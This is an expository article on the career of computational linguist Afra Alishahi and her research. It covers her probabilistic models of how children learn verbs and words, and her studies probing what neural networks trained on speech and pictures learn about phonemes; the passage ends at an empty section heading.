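# Afra Alishahi: Career and Research on Language Learning and Neural Networks

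## Career: Toronto, Saarland and Tilburg

Afra Alishahi is Professor of Computational Linguistics in the Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Computational linguistics uses computer programs to study or process human language, and Alishahi's research focuses on learning. For roughly the first decade, she wrote programs that learn words and verbs from the kind of input a child gets, and compared their behaviour with children's. From about 2015 she turned to neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, and studied what they learn about language. In 2018 she co-organised the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on that topic which has since become a series.

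### First papers and the Toronto doctorate

Alishahi's publication list at Tilburg University starts in 1996 with a paper on simulating how ants find food, written with Ramin Ghourchian. Three papers with Caro Lucas followed in 1997 and 1998. One, for a Tehran conference on information technology in Iran's power industry, described a system for presenting statistics. The other two were about sorting documents and concepts into groups, and one of them used what its title calls a hybrid neural network. None of these papers concerned children or language learning. The next entry on the list is from 2005.

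Alishahi completed a PhD in computer science at the University of Toronto in 2008, as a member of its computational linguistics group. Her supervisor was the computational linguist Suzanne Stevenson, who co-authored every paper on Alishahi's publication list from 2005 to 2008. Her thesis, *A Probabilistic Model of Early Argument Structure Acquisition* (2008), presented a program that learns how to use verbs. She also worked with Stevenson and Afsaneh Fazly, another computational linguist, on a program that learns what words mean, and Fazly was lead author of the main papers about it. Both lines of work were recognised early. According to the biography that accompanies her textbook, Alishahi was runner-up for the best student paper at the Cognitive Science Society's conference in 2005 and a winner of its language modelling prize in 2008.

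### Why build a program that learns a language

Children learn to talk within a few years, mostly without lessons, and nobody can directly observe the mental process. Linguists and psychologists have theories about it, but a theory stated in words can leave many details unspecified. A computational model specifies some of them. Alhama and Alishahi (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Computational Models of Language Learning*, define such a model as a formal description of how linguistic input turns into mental representations or into behaviour, such as pointing at the thing a word names. The model is nearly always a program. Researchers give it sentences like those a child hears, often transcripts of parents talking to their children, and check whether it gets the same things right and wrong as children do, in the same order.

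Freudenthal and Alishahi (2014), in *Computational models of Language Development*, explain the advantages of computational modeling. Researchers must specify every assumption about the input and the learning mechanism before a program will run. They also control all of the program's input, which no one could do with a child, and can therefore separate what was built in from what was learned. They can change one part of the mechanism and run the program again on the same data to see what difference the change makes. They can also try out conditions that no experimenter has yet tested on children, which yields predictions to check.

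One of their examples is how English speakers turn "The boy is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. "The boy who is smiling is happy" contains "is" twice, and a child who had learned only to move the first one would ask "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children rarely make this mistake, although they seldom hear the sentences that would teach them to avoid it. Such facts have long been used as evidence that people are born with some knowledge of grammar. But modellers have shown that a program with no grammar, only statistics on which words tend to follow which in speech to children, can rate the correct question as more likely than the incorrect one. At least for this construction, the speech children hear contains enough information to favour the correct form.

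That result weakens the claim that children cannot learn such a thing from what they hear. It does not show that they learn it this way, because different mechanisms can produce the same output from the same input. Freudenthal and Alishahi stress that even the most successful model can hardly prove that people use a particular strategy, and that hypotheses drawn from it need to be tested in experiments. They also note that the question-forming models explain only one detailed pattern in children's speech.

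A model is also more informative about children if it works under similar limits, a requirement modellers call cognitive plausibility. A program that stores every sentence perfectly, or takes in all its data at once, may solve the problem in a way no child could. In a research statement on her older Tilburg University pages, Alishahi describes the challenge she set herself as learning the abstract properties of language from usage alone, "without built-in knowledge of language structure". That puts her on the usage-based side of the argument over innate grammar. On this view, children start from individual words and phrases and work up to general patterns.

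### Saarland and the textbook

From August 2008 to August 2011, Alishahi was a postdoctoral fellow in the Department of Computational Linguistics and Phonetics at Saarland University in Germany. She belonged to the computational psycholinguistics group, which models how people process language. She and Matthew Crocker, a psycholinguist at Saarland, organised a summer school in June 2009. Her first paper with Grzegorz Chrupała, also from 2009, was about how a learner comes to sort words into categories such as noun and verb. Chrupała later became her colleague at Tilburg, where he runs a laboratory on learning language from speech and vision together. He is a co-author on most of her work on neural networks.

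While at Saarland, Alishahi also introduced newcomers to the field. In 2009 she gave a tutorial, *Computational Modeling of Human Language Acquisition*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Singapore. In 2010 she and Fazly taught a five-day course on the subject at the European Summer School in Logic, Language and Information (ESSLLI) in Copenhagen. She gave graduate lectures and seminars on it at Saarland as well.

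The textbook, *Computational Modeling of Human Language Acquisition*, came out in November 2010 under the same title as the tutorial. It is short, at 107 pages, and is written for cognitive scientists who want to know what computational methods are available and for computational linguists who know the methods but not the research on children. After an overview and a chapter on modelling in general, it covers how children learn words, then the rules for combining them, then the links between a sentence's form and its meaning. For each topic, Alishahi explains what makes the task hard and what experiments with children have found before she turns to the models and some case studies, which makes the evidence from children the standard for judging a model.

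In March 2009, Alishahi co-organised a workshop in Athens on cognitive aspects of computational language acquisition with Thierry Poibeau and Aline Villavicencio. The three later edited a volume of the same name with Anna Korhonen. Its opening chapter, *Computational Modeling as a Methodology for Studying Human Language Learning* (2012), by Poibeau, Villavicencio and colleagues, reuses excerpts from the textbook.

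### Tilburg: posts, ranks and grants

Alishahi moved to Tilburg in September 2011 as an assistant professor in the Department of Communication and Information Sciences. Her present department did not exist until 2017, according to ict-research.nl's *AI research at Tilburg University* (2022), which describes its unusual position in the university. Most universities put artificial intelligence in a computer science faculty, whereas Tilburg combines it with cognitive science in a school of humanities. That suits Alishahi, whose programs were theories of child learning from the start. The exact date she joined the department could not be established. It cannot have been before 2017 and may have been somewhat later, since an older personal page, whose latest news is a role at a 2018 conference, still gives her original department.

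The record of her academic ranks is also incomplete. Her Tilburg University staff profile gives her title as "prof.dr.", but the career summary on the same page, evidently out of date, lists her as an assistant professor from 2011 to the present. Her older personal page lists her as an associate professor, which places that promotion no later than about 2018. No date was found for her promotion to full professor. She did not yet hold that rank in November 2019, when the title page of a Tilburg doctoral thesis listed her as "Dr." directly below a colleague listed as "Prof. Dr." In March 2024, Tilburg University's *Full Professor Computational Linguistics* (2024) advertised a new chair to lead the computational linguistics group and described the group's 14 staff as lecturers, assistant professors and associate professors. Alishahi was probably among them, in which case her promotion came later.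 Her current title matches that of the advertised chair, but the advertisement names no candidate, so the match alone does not show that she was appointed to it.

In 2015, Alishahi received an Aspasia grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), under a scheme meant to bring more women into senior academic posts. NWO also funded "Learning to Communicate via Social and Linguistic Interactions", a project with her Tilburg colleagues Paul Vogt and Emiel Krahmer. She lists this grant next to the Aspasia grant but gives no year. In 2016, the three of them and Moinuddin Haque published a paper on a subject close to the project's, a neural network that generates patterns of interaction between children and adults.

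Also in 2015, Alishahi chaired the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) with Alessandro Moschitti. She had run the tracks on human language learning or processing at two other large conferences, in 2012 and 2013. In 2017, she, Marie Barking and Chrupała won the CoNLL best paper award for a study of speech sounds in a neural network. The dblp entry for the first BlackboxNLP proceedings, from 2018, lists her as an editor with Chrupała and Tal Linzen.

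### Neural networks and their representations

The Toronto models were probabilistic. Such a program keeps a running count of features in its input and uses the counts to calculate which interpretation or sentence is most likely. The researcher chooses the features in advance, such as the verb, the number of participants and their order. If the program then makes a childlike mistake, the researcher can inspect it to see why.

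A neural network is harder to interpret. Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala, in *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, trace the idea of neural networks to the brain, where very many simple and nearly identical cells are connected to one another. In an artificial network, each unit receives numbers from other units or from outside, multiplies each number by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a new number that depends on the sum. The units are usually arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The connection strengths are more or less random at the start, so the network's output is useless. Training compares the output with what it should have been and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for a great many examples.

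Such a network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not in rules that someone wrote. These strengths affect the numbers that each layer produces for an input, and those numbers are the layer's representation of that input. A layer with 300 units represents the word "dog" as a list of 300 numbers, which can be thought of as a position in a space with 300 dimensions. Words that the network treats alike end up near each other in this space. Kádár (2019), in *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations*, describes two ways to learn such positions. A program can learn to predict a word from the words around it, which gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. It can also learn from sentences paired with pictures, in which case training moves each sentence close to its own picture and away from the others. The second way is closer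 to a child's situation, since a child hears "dog" with a dog in view.

But the units are not labeled. One of the 300 numbers might indicate whether a word is a noun, or that information might be spread over all of them, or it might be missing. A network can perform well without its makers knowing which is true. That is a serious drawback for someone who builds models to explain how learning works, and much of Alishahi's research since 2015 has addressed it.

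### Doctoral students

Ákos Kádár's thesis follows the same path. Kádár defended it at Tilburg on 13 November 2019, with Alishahi as main supervisor and Chrupała as second supervisor. NWO funded the work. The first study models word learning in the tradition of the Toronto work, but its model learns from photographs. The second develops techniques for interpreting what a network has learned about sentences, and the later chapters use pictures in translation and in learning several languages together.

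Hosein Mohebbi began a doctorate in November 2021 under Alishahi, Chrupała and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. The position is part of InDeep, a Dutch consortium that studies how to interpret neural networks for text and sound. Mohebbi was due to finish in 2025, but cannot have done so before 11 December, when InDeep reports that Gabriele Sarti of Groningen became the first of its doctoral candidates to finish. Mohebbi, Alishahi and Zuidema were among the five presenters of *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial on methods made for the Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models.

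Two other researchers worked closely with Alishahi around the time of their doctorates, though it is less clear whether she formally supervised them. Yevgen Matusevych wrote seven papers with her between 2013 and 2017, six of them with Ad Backus, a Tilburg specialist in bilingualism. Matusevych's thesis, *Learning Constructions from Bilingual Exposure*, uses computational models to study second language learning, because learners' histories differ so much that it is hard to isolate any single cause through experiments. Lieke Gelderloos, a doctoral student in Alishahi's department who co-wrote speech research with her, built a model of word learning that chooses its own input, whereas most such models take whatever they receive. Gelderloos found that learners learn faster and more robustly when they use an estimate of their own word knowledge to choose what to hear about next.

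## Models of how children learn verbs and words

### The puzzle of "fall"

Children say things like "Don't you fall me down", an example that the psycholinguist Melissa Bowerman reported in 1982. A child who says this has noticed that many English verbs of movement work both with and without an object, as in "The girl dropped the chain" and "The chain dropped into the box", but "fall" works only without one. Children eventually stop making this mistake, with little or no help from adults correcting them. They cannot simply avoid every use they have not heard, because adults also use verbs in new ways. Anyone can understand "The fly buzzed into the room", although "buzz" normally describes a sound.

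At first children use verbs correctly by copying what they have heard. Then they begin to apply general patterns and get some verbs wrong, but later they get those verbs right again. Psychologists call this drop and recovery in accuracy a U-shaped learning curve.

The verb model in Alishahi's thesis was an attempt to produce this curve with one learning mechanism and no built-in grammar. Alishahi and Stevenson (2008), in *A Computational Model of Early Argument Structure Acquisition*, describe it in full. Each item of input pairs a sentence with a description of the scene it is about. The program reduces the pair to a frame, a record of six features, and discards everything else, including the nouns. For "Tim kicks the ball" the frame would look roughly like this:

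| Feature | Value | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Verb (or preposition) | kick | 25 |
| Basic elements of its meaning | cause, contact | 12 |
| Number of participants | 2 | 6 |
| Roles of the participants | agent (the doer), theme (the thing acted on) | 10 |
| Kinds of participant | human, object | 13 |
| Sentence pattern | participant, verb, participant | 15 |

### How frames become constructions

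The program sorts frames into constructions that are not defined in advance. For each new frame F, it scores every existing construction k as P(k) × P(F|k) and also scores the option of starting a new one. It puts the frame in the construction with the highest score, which by Bayes's rule is the most probable construction given the frame.

P(k) measures how common the construction is. If the program has processed n frames and n_k of them belong to construction k, then P(k) = n_k/(n + 1). A new construction gets the remaining probability, 1/(n + 1), so new constructions become less likely as the program processes more frames.

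P(F|k) measures how well frame F fits construction k. It is the product of six probabilities, one for each feature. Each probability is close to the share of frames in k that have the same value as F for that feature, and is calculated as (count + λ)/(n_k + λα). Here "count" is the number of frames in k with that value, α is the feature's number of possible values from the table, and λ is a constant, 0.0001, that keeps the result above zero. For a new construction, which has no frames yet, each probability is 1/α.

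Suppose the program has processed six transitive frames (with an object, like "Mary made cake") and three intransitive ones (without, like "John came"), and has sorted them into two constructions. The tenth frame is transitive. On the sentence pattern alone, the scores are:

| Option | P(k) | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 6/10 | 6.0001/6.0015, about 1 | 0.6 |
| Intransitive | 3/10 | 0.0001/3.0015, about 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
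| New construction | 1/10 | 1/15, about 0.07 | 0.007 |

The program groups the frame with the transitives. For a pattern the program had never encountered, both existing constructions would score about 0.00001, and the new one would score highest, at 0.007. The transitives have a higher P(k) because they are common, but their poorer fit would cancel this out.

In the full calculation, a frame that matches an existing construction on five features and differs on one can still join it, because the probability of all six features under a new construction is only about one in 3.5 million, the product of the six values of 1/α. Alishahi and Stevenson calculated that λ would have to be around 10⁻⁷ to restrict constructions to identical frames, and they chose a much larger value so that similar frames could share a construction. They concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that other values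 need testing.

To produce a sentence, the program takes a frame with no sentence pattern and fills in the most probable one. It calculates how likely each pattern is in each construction, weights that by how probable the construction is given the rest of the frame, and adds up the results for each pattern. Because the verb is one of the features, constructions that already contain "fall" have a large advantage when the verb is "fall". Common constructions also have an advantage because their prior probability, P(k), is higher. Early on, no construction is common enough to outweigh the examples the program has seen of a verb, so it imitates those examples. As the transitive construction becomes more common, it can outweigh the few examples of a rare verb. Once the program has seen more examples of that verb, they outweigh the construction again.

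### What the verb model did

No large collection of speech to children came with descriptions of the scenes, so Alishahi and Stevenson generated their model's input. They chose 13 verbs that mothers often used with three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, and counted by hand how often each verb occurred in each frame in those conversations. A program then created random items in the same proportions. To imitate a child's imperfect perception, they removed one feature from two in every five items. Half of these items stayed incomplete, and in the other half the model filled the gap with its best prediction, which was often wrong early in training.

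They compared the constructions after 50 and 500 items. After 50, five runs on different random input differed in the kind of meaning linked to an intransitive sentence, and in most of them one or two verbs such as "play" or "go" dominated. After 500, the runs gave largely the same result. The U-shaped curve was clearest for single verbs. It appeared often for "go". For the rarer "fall", it appeared later but still in most runs. Across all verbs together, it was only roughly visible.

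For "fall", Alishahi and Stevenson included someone who caused the fall in half the scenes, as when Adam pushes blocks over, but always kept the sentence intransitive. Such scenes resemble those that go with transitive sentences. In all ten runs, the program at some point used "fall" with an object, which never occurred in its input, and later stopped after receiving only more examples of "fall". The order of events is the same as in children, but the pace is not comparable because "fall" made up about 1% of the input, so 500 items contain only about five examples. Alishahi and Stevenson do not try to match the model to children's ages. They also chose the 50% figure themselves, and the mistake depends on such scenes occurring.

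In 1999, the psychologist Nameera Akhtar taught children made-up verbs in word orders that English doesn't use. Two- and three-year-olds copied the odd order about half the time and corrected it to normal English order the other half. Four-year-olds nearly always corrected it. Alishahi and Stevenson ran a similar test on their program, giving it the sentence "kitty doggy gorp" after different amounts of training. It copied the order 90% of the time after 10 training items, 70% after 50, 40% after 100 and never after 150.

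After recovering from its mistakes, the program could still interpret verbs used in new ways. For example, it could interpret "kitty dance doggy under table" even after 500 items in which "dance" never had an object. By analogy with verbs such as "put", it gave the highest probability to a meaning of causing something, followed by movement. But the model cannot distinguish acceptable new uses, such as "The child hammered the putty flat", from unacceptable ones, such as "The child played the game finished", because its descriptions of meaning are too simple to capture the difference.

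The biggest simplification is that the program receives each scene already analysed, with the roles labelled, irrelevant events left out and the meaning of every word supplied. Alishahi and Stevenson call the assumption about word meanings unrealistic, since children probably learn words and argument structure together. They took up the learning of roles in a separate 2007 paper, and a second model addressed word meanings.

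### Learning what words mean

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a rabbit run past while a local says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its running, "Look!", or something unrelated. A child faces the same difficulty with every new word. One solution is cross-situational learning, in which the child infers a word's meaning from what recurs across the situations where the word is heard.

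Fazly, Alishahi and Stevenson (2010), in *A Probabilistic Computational Model of Cross-Situational Word Learning*, turned this idea into a program by adapting an early method of machine translation. The program treats the words of a sentence as one language and the contents of the scene as another, and learns which translates into which. For every word w it stores a probability p(m|w) for each possible meaning m. At first all meanings are equally probable, at 1 in 8,500. It then processes one item at a time, in three steps:

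1. It divides each meaning in the scene among the words in the sentence. Word w gets the share p(m|w)/Σp(m|w′). The sum covers every word in the sentence plus a dummy word, which absorbs meanings that the sentence does not mention.
2. It adds this share to a running total for the pair, assoc(w, m).
3. It recalculates p(m|w) as (assoc(w, m) + λ)/(Σassoc(w, m′) + 8,500λ), where λ is now 0.00001.

In a made-up example, the program receives "red ball" and then "big ball", each with a scene that contains only the two matching meanings. In the first item it has no basis for telling the words apart, so "red", "ball" and the dummy word each get a third of each meaning. The probabilities that "ball" means BALL and that it means RED both rise to 0.44. In the second item BALL already has strong links and BIG has none, so "big" gets about 0.82 of BIG. Afterwards "ball" means BALL with a probability of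 0.62, while "big" means BIG with a probability of 0.91 after a single appearance. Words that the program partly knows make new ones easier to learn, which explains much of its childlike behaviour.

The sentences came from recordings of adults talking to 12 children aged between 20 months and three years. Fazly and colleagues constructed the scenes themselves, giving every word its own meaning symbol. To make the task harder, they used only every other sentence and added to its scene the meanings from the sentence they had skipped, assuming that neighbouring sentences usually concern the same scene. This added 78% more meanings on average. In a fifth of the items, they also deleted the meaning of one word. They counted a word as learned once its correct meaning passed a probability of 0.7. After 20,000 items, the program had learned about 70% of the words, compared with 90% without the extra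 meanings, and the deletions made little difference.

### The vocabulary spurt and fast mapping

Some children seem to learn words slowly at first and then suddenly much faster. One explanation of this vocabulary spurt is that the way they learn changes, for instance when they realise that things have names. Other researchers think the increase is gradual and comes from hearing more language. Fazly and colleagues trained the program separately on the speech to each of the 12 children. It generally needed fewer examples to learn words it first encountered late, although its learning mechanism never changed. That supports the second view, but the shape of the growth curve also depended on the threshold for counting a word as learned. Early growth was very steep at a threshold of 0.5 and gradual at 0.9.

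The model also predicts that longer sentences slow learning, because they allow more possible pairings of words and meanings. In two studies, however, children whose mothers used longer sentences had better vocabularies. Fazly and colleagues note that these mothers also used a greater variety of words, which might explain the result.

Two-year-olds are good at fast mapping. If they see a ball and an unfamiliar object and hear "give me the dax", they choose the unfamiliar object. Some psychologists attribute this to mutual exclusivity, a bias towards expecting each thing to have only one name. The program has no information about "dax", so Fazly and colleagues calculated the probability of the word given each object, rather than of each object given the word. It was 0.99 for the unfamiliar object and 0.12 for the ball, because the ball was already strongly linked to the word "ball".

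Studies disagree on whether children remember such words afterwards, and the model's results suggest that the disagreement comes from which objects were included in the test. When the later test offered two objects that had each appeared once with a new name, the right one scored 0.995 and the wrong one 0.47. When Fazly and colleagues added a third object that was completely new, it scored 0.99, too close to the right object's score to be ruled out. The study in which children did badly had also included a completely new object.

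Fazly and colleagues argue from these results that much of word learning needs no special mechanism, because general statistical learning produces the same patterns when given enough input. They also acknowledge that the model does not use word order or social cues, such as where the speaker is looking, and that it treats "cow" and "animal" as unrelated.

### One guess or many

The 2010 model keeps a score for every meaning that has accompanied a word. In *The Pursuit of Word Meanings* (2017), Stevens, Gleitman and colleagues doubt that people do this. Earlier experiments had shown that adults and one-year-olds can learn made-up words from a series of scenes, none of which makes a word's meaning clear on its own. This could be because they track every pairing, but a learner could also succeed by making one guess, remembering only that guess and checking it the next time the word comes up.

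In their own model, Pursuit, the learner retrieves only its best guess so far at a word's meaning when the word comes up. If that meaning is in the scene, its score A rises to A + γ(1 − A), where γ is 0.02, and the learner ignores everything else. If it is missing, its score falls to A(1 − γ), and the learner picks another meaning at random from the scene and raises that meaning's score.

Stevens and colleagues illustrate this with "mipen", a made-up word that occurs five times, each time with three possible referents in view. An elephant is present every time except the fourth. A learner who first guesses "elephant" confirms it twice, fails to find it once, tries "cat", and then returns to "elephant", which still has the higher score. A learner who counts every referent in view also ends up preferring "elephant", but only slightly more than a long list of alternatives.

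They compared Pursuit with the 2010 model and two others on 680 sentences from videos of mothers playing with their infants, in which they had labelled the visible objects by hand. Pursuit did as well as the models that track everything under many conditions, while storing far less. It also best matched the results of several laboratory experiments with people. These results are evidence against the 2010 model as a description of what people remember, but not against its method's ability to learn a vocabulary.

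Nematzadeh, Shekarchi and colleagues (2020), in *Competition in Cross-situational Word Learning*, object that the data set was very small. It also contained little uncertainty, since only concrete nouns had labelled meanings. The 2010 model used far more data, but its scenes came from the sentences themselves and not from anything a child saw. The dispute has lasted, and a review of the field, *What have we learned from 15 years of research on cross-situational word learning?*, presents gradual association and single guesses as the two most influential accounts.

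Stevens and colleagues also say that the 2010 model has mutual exclusivity built in. They have a point, because in step 1 a word with a strong link to a meaning leaves less of that meaning for the other words. Fazly and colleagues had acknowledged this contrast, but considered it different from mutual exclusivity because it applies only within a sentence, not across the whole vocabulary.

Nematzadeh and colleagues, including Stevenson, tested the effects of two kinds of competition in the 2010 model. Words compete for a meaning within a sentence, and in step 3 all the meanings ever encountered compete for a word, because their probabilities have to add up to one. The researchers trained six versions of the model, with different combinations of competition, on 6,000 items each. The versions without competition within the sentence did worst. The best version kept the competition among words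 but dropped the competition among all meanings. On words that had appeared fewer than five times, it scored 0.93 and the original scored 0.89, while the other four versions scored at least 0.24 lower. When the scenes contained extra meanings, its average score fell by 12% and the original's by 21%.

The improved version can also learn words with two meanings, such as "bat". In the original version, a second meaning takes probability away from the first, and Fazly and colleagues themselves reported that neither meaning then passes the threshold.

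The claim that children need no special mechanism has to be narrowed. The 2010 model has no separate rule about names, but it learns well because words compete for meanings, and that competition produces much of the effect of mutual exclusivity. Even the improved version has some competition among meanings, since its test score measures how far the correct meaning stands out from the rest. Nematzadeh and colleagues regard that as part of understanding a word. They did not run Pursuit on their larger data, so their results do not show whether learners keep one guess or many.

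### Sentence context and second languages

The 2010 model treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, so it cannot use the clue that whatever someone eats is probably food. In 2012, Alishahi, Fazly, Judith Koehne and Matthew Crocker addressed this by adding a form of attention, in which the rest of the sentence makes some meanings in the scene more likely candidates for a new word. Koehne and Crocker had studied how adults learning a new language combine the context of a sentence with what recurs across situations. Stevens and colleagues included a modified version of the 2012 model in their comparison. Their version favours strong early candidates, as Pursuit does, because it divides each word's credit among the meanings in view, whereas the 2010 model divides each meaning among the words. Alishahi, Yevgen Matusevych and Ad Backus also extended the verb model to second-language learners,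 who have to form constructions from the verb uses of two languages.

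## Speech sounds inside a neural network

### From word classes to pictures

Alishahi's first papers with Chrupała examined how children learn that "train" and "tunnel" are one kind of word and "do" and "will" another, which the verb and word models had not covered. *Lexical Category Acquisition as an Incremental Process* (2009) presented a program that sorts words by their neighbours. It goes through transcribed speech to a child one word at a time and notes the two words before and the two after. It then adds the word to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. After 78,000 words addressed to one child, Anne, it had formed 690 groups. One contained "do", "are", "will" and "have", and another "train", "tunnel", "hole" and "king".

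To test the groups, Alishahi and Chrupała had the program guess a missing word from its neighbours. A guess scored 1 if the right word was first on the program's list, 1/2 if it was second, and so on. The groups averaged 0.23, compared with 0.08 for the 60 grammatical classes, such as noun and verb, that annotators had marked in the transcripts. Alishahi and Chrupała concluded that finer groups than the traditional ones are more useful for such tasks, and doubted that people form the traditional ones at all.

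The advantage was smaller in the follow-up, *Online Entropy-based Model of Lexical Category Acquisition* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2010). Its program put each word in the group that least increased H(X|Y) + H(Y), where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. This rule balances making the words and contexts in each group alike, which lowers the first term, against having few groups, which lowers the second. Using only the best group for each gap, the program scored 0.31 and the annotators' classes 0.35, though the annotators, unlike the program, had seen the missing word. When the program combined guesses from all its groups, it scored 0.36, slightly above the annotators' classes. *Concurrent Acquisition of Word Meaning and Lexical Categories* (Alishahi and Chrupała, 2012) then combined this kind of learning with the learning of word meanings.

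All these programs received words as ready-made symbols, and researchers also supplied any meanings they needed. At Tilburg, Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi replaced the prepared meanings with photographs in *Learning language through pictures* (2015). Their neural network, Imaginet, processes a caption one word at a time along two parallel pathways. One predicts the next word at every step. The other predicts the picture after the last word, represented by 4,096 numbers that a separate image-recognition network computes from it. Training minimises αL_T + (1 − α)L_V, where L_T is the error in predicting words, L_V is the error in predicting the picture, and α was 0.1.

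Setting α to 0 or 1 switches off one of the pathways, so the researchers could measure what each contributes. They compared the network's word representations with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. On one standard set of pairs, the correlation was 0.63 with both pathways, 0.57 with pictures alone and 0.53 with text alone. The network also used word order, which the Toronto word model ignored. Given a caption about "a variety of kitchen utensils", it treated the utensils as the topic, but when the researchers scrambled the words, it treated the kitchen as the topic.

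### From text to speech

A network trained on text is spared part of the work a child must do, because text has spaces between words and a word looks the same every time. Speech has no reliable gaps between words, and no two pronunciations are identical. Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, took an intermediate step by giving a network captions as strings of phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, so that it had to find the words itself. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, used sound instead of transcriptions.

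Their visually grounded speech model starts from 13 numbers for each short slice of a recording, which summarise the slice's loudness and balance of frequencies. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring slices and shortens the sequence to about a third of its length. Next are five recurrent layers of 512 units, which carry their state from one moment to the next so that earlier sounds affect how they process later ones. An attention layer then takes a weighted average over time to produce the utterance's embedding, a single list of 512 numbers. A simpler component converts the 4,096 numbers that represent the picture into an embedding in the same space.

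Training moves each spoken caption u close to its own picture i and away from the others. For every wrong caption u′, the penalty is

max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u′, i)]

where d is the distance between two points and α is now a margin. An equivalent penalty applies to every wrong picture, and training adjusts the connections to reduce the total. Suppose that the margin is 0.2 and the right caption lies 0.3 from its picture. A wrong caption at 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.1, although it is already farther away than the right one. At 0.5 or beyond it incurs none, and the network gains nothing by pushing it farther. Nothing in this procedure tells the network what a word or a phoneme is.

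The network learned to connect speech and pictures reasonably well. Given a spoken caption and 5,000 pictures, it placed the right picture in its top ten 44% of the time, compared with 57% for a similar network that received the captions as text. Anyone could look up a word's meaning in the Toronto word model, but finding out what this network had learned took further experiments.

Chrupała and colleagues found that the length of an utterance was easiest to predict from the second recurrent layer, and whether it contained a given word from the fourth. Higher layers were generally better for telling apart words that sound the same, such as "sale" and "sail", which can be distinguished only by the rest of the sentence. The lower layers thus seemed to hold more information about an utterance's form, and the higher layers more about its meaning.

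### The phoneme study

In their prize-winning CoNLL paper, *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) looked for phonemes in the same network. Phonemes are hard to find in a recording because the mouth shapes each sound in anticipation of the next. The /d/ in "dee" differs physically from the /d/ in "doo". Listeners notice the difference when the two consonants are cut out and played alone, but they hear the same /d/ in the full syllables. Even infants a few months old react when a sound crosses the boundary between /b/ and /p/, but not when it changes without crossing it. Alishahi and her colleagues wanted to know whether a network that only matches captions with pictures would also learn to ignore such variation.

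The first of four experiments used a diagnostic classifier, or probe, a simple model trained to predict a linguistic property from a network's representations. If it succeeds, researchers reason, the representations must encode that property. Alishahi and colleagues took 5,000 spoken captions, used alignment software to locate every phoneme, and averaged each layer's values over the phoneme's duration. They trained a separate classifier for each layer on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give an error rate of 89%. Even a classifier trained on the input features did much better than that, and those trained on the first two recurrent layers did best. Accuracy then declined from layer to layer, but a good deal of phoneme information remained in the fifth.

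The discrimination experiment used 34,288 triples of syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my", and needed no classifier. "Me" shares its consonant with "my" and its vowel with "be", while "be" and "my" share no phonemes. If a layer represents phonemes well, "my" should be closer to "me" than to "be". Guessing would be right half the time.

| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input features | 0.72 |
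| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final embedding | 0.67 |

The rise to 0.84 suggests that the lower layers reduce the differences that neighbouring sounds cause in a phoneme, much as listeners do with /d/. The fall afterwards fits the training objective, because a shared /m/ does not help match a caption to its picture, so training does not reward keeping "me" and "my" close together. By the final embedding, the phonemes are harder to tell apart than in the raw input.

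The information may still be there. Huo and Dunbar point out in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) that a similarity measure covering all of a representation's dimensions can miss information that occupies only some of them. Phonemes might count for less in the distances between syllables because the upper layers contain more of other kinds of information.

The experiment on synonyms supports this reading. Alishahi and colleagues chose 25 pairs of synonyms, took captions containing one word of a pair, and made copies with the other word in its place. They then trained a classifier to predict which of the two words an utterance contained. Because both versions had the same meaning, the classifier had to rely on sound. It made few errors with any of the five recurrent layers and far more with the final embedding. The network therefore kept the form of words almost to the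 end, and the attention layer was mainly responsible for filtering it out.

In the remaining experiment, a clustering program built a family tree by repeatedly joining the phonemes, or groups of phonemes, whose representations were closest. In the first recurrent layer, the branches largely matched the classes that linguists use, such as vowels, nasals (/m/, /n/) and fricatives (/f/, /s/). The exceptions made some sense, because /b/ and /g/ ended up among vowels that speakers pronounce with similar lip or tongue positions.

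All the speech in the study was synthetic. A text-to-speech program read out the captions in one voice, at a steady pace and without background noise. The network could learn to ignore the effect of neighbouring sounds, but it never had to cope with different speakers, which is a large part of the problem for a child. Alishahi and colleagues used synthetic speech because the collections of human speech with pictures were too small to train such a model reliably. On the team's largest collection, which had 8,000 pictures, the 2017 architecture ranked the right picture in the top ten out of 1,000 only 25% of the time.

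### Does the classifier do the learning?

A diagnostic classifier learns from labelled examples, in this case thousands of phonemes. When it succeeds, the network may already have separated the sounds by phoneme, or the classifier may have learned to separate them using the network's activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how serious this can be. They trained classifiers to predict words' parts of speech from the representations of a text network, then trained them on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label. No network could contain those labels, so a classifier could only memorise them. A classifier with one hidden layer got 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums, got 97.2% and 71.2%. The first classifier's score on parts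 of speech was therefore much weaker evidence about the network, because that classifier could memorise far more.

Alishahi and colleagues had used a linear classifier, the safer of the two kinds, and argued that no single experiment should be trusted, since each depends on choices such as the type of classifier. Their discrimination and clustering experiments avoid Hewitt and Liang's objection because they don't involve training a classifier. However, none of the four experiments included an untrained network for comparison. If a network with random connections gave similar results, the encoding of phonemes would be due more to the network's structure than to anything it had learned.

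### The 2020 comparison of methods

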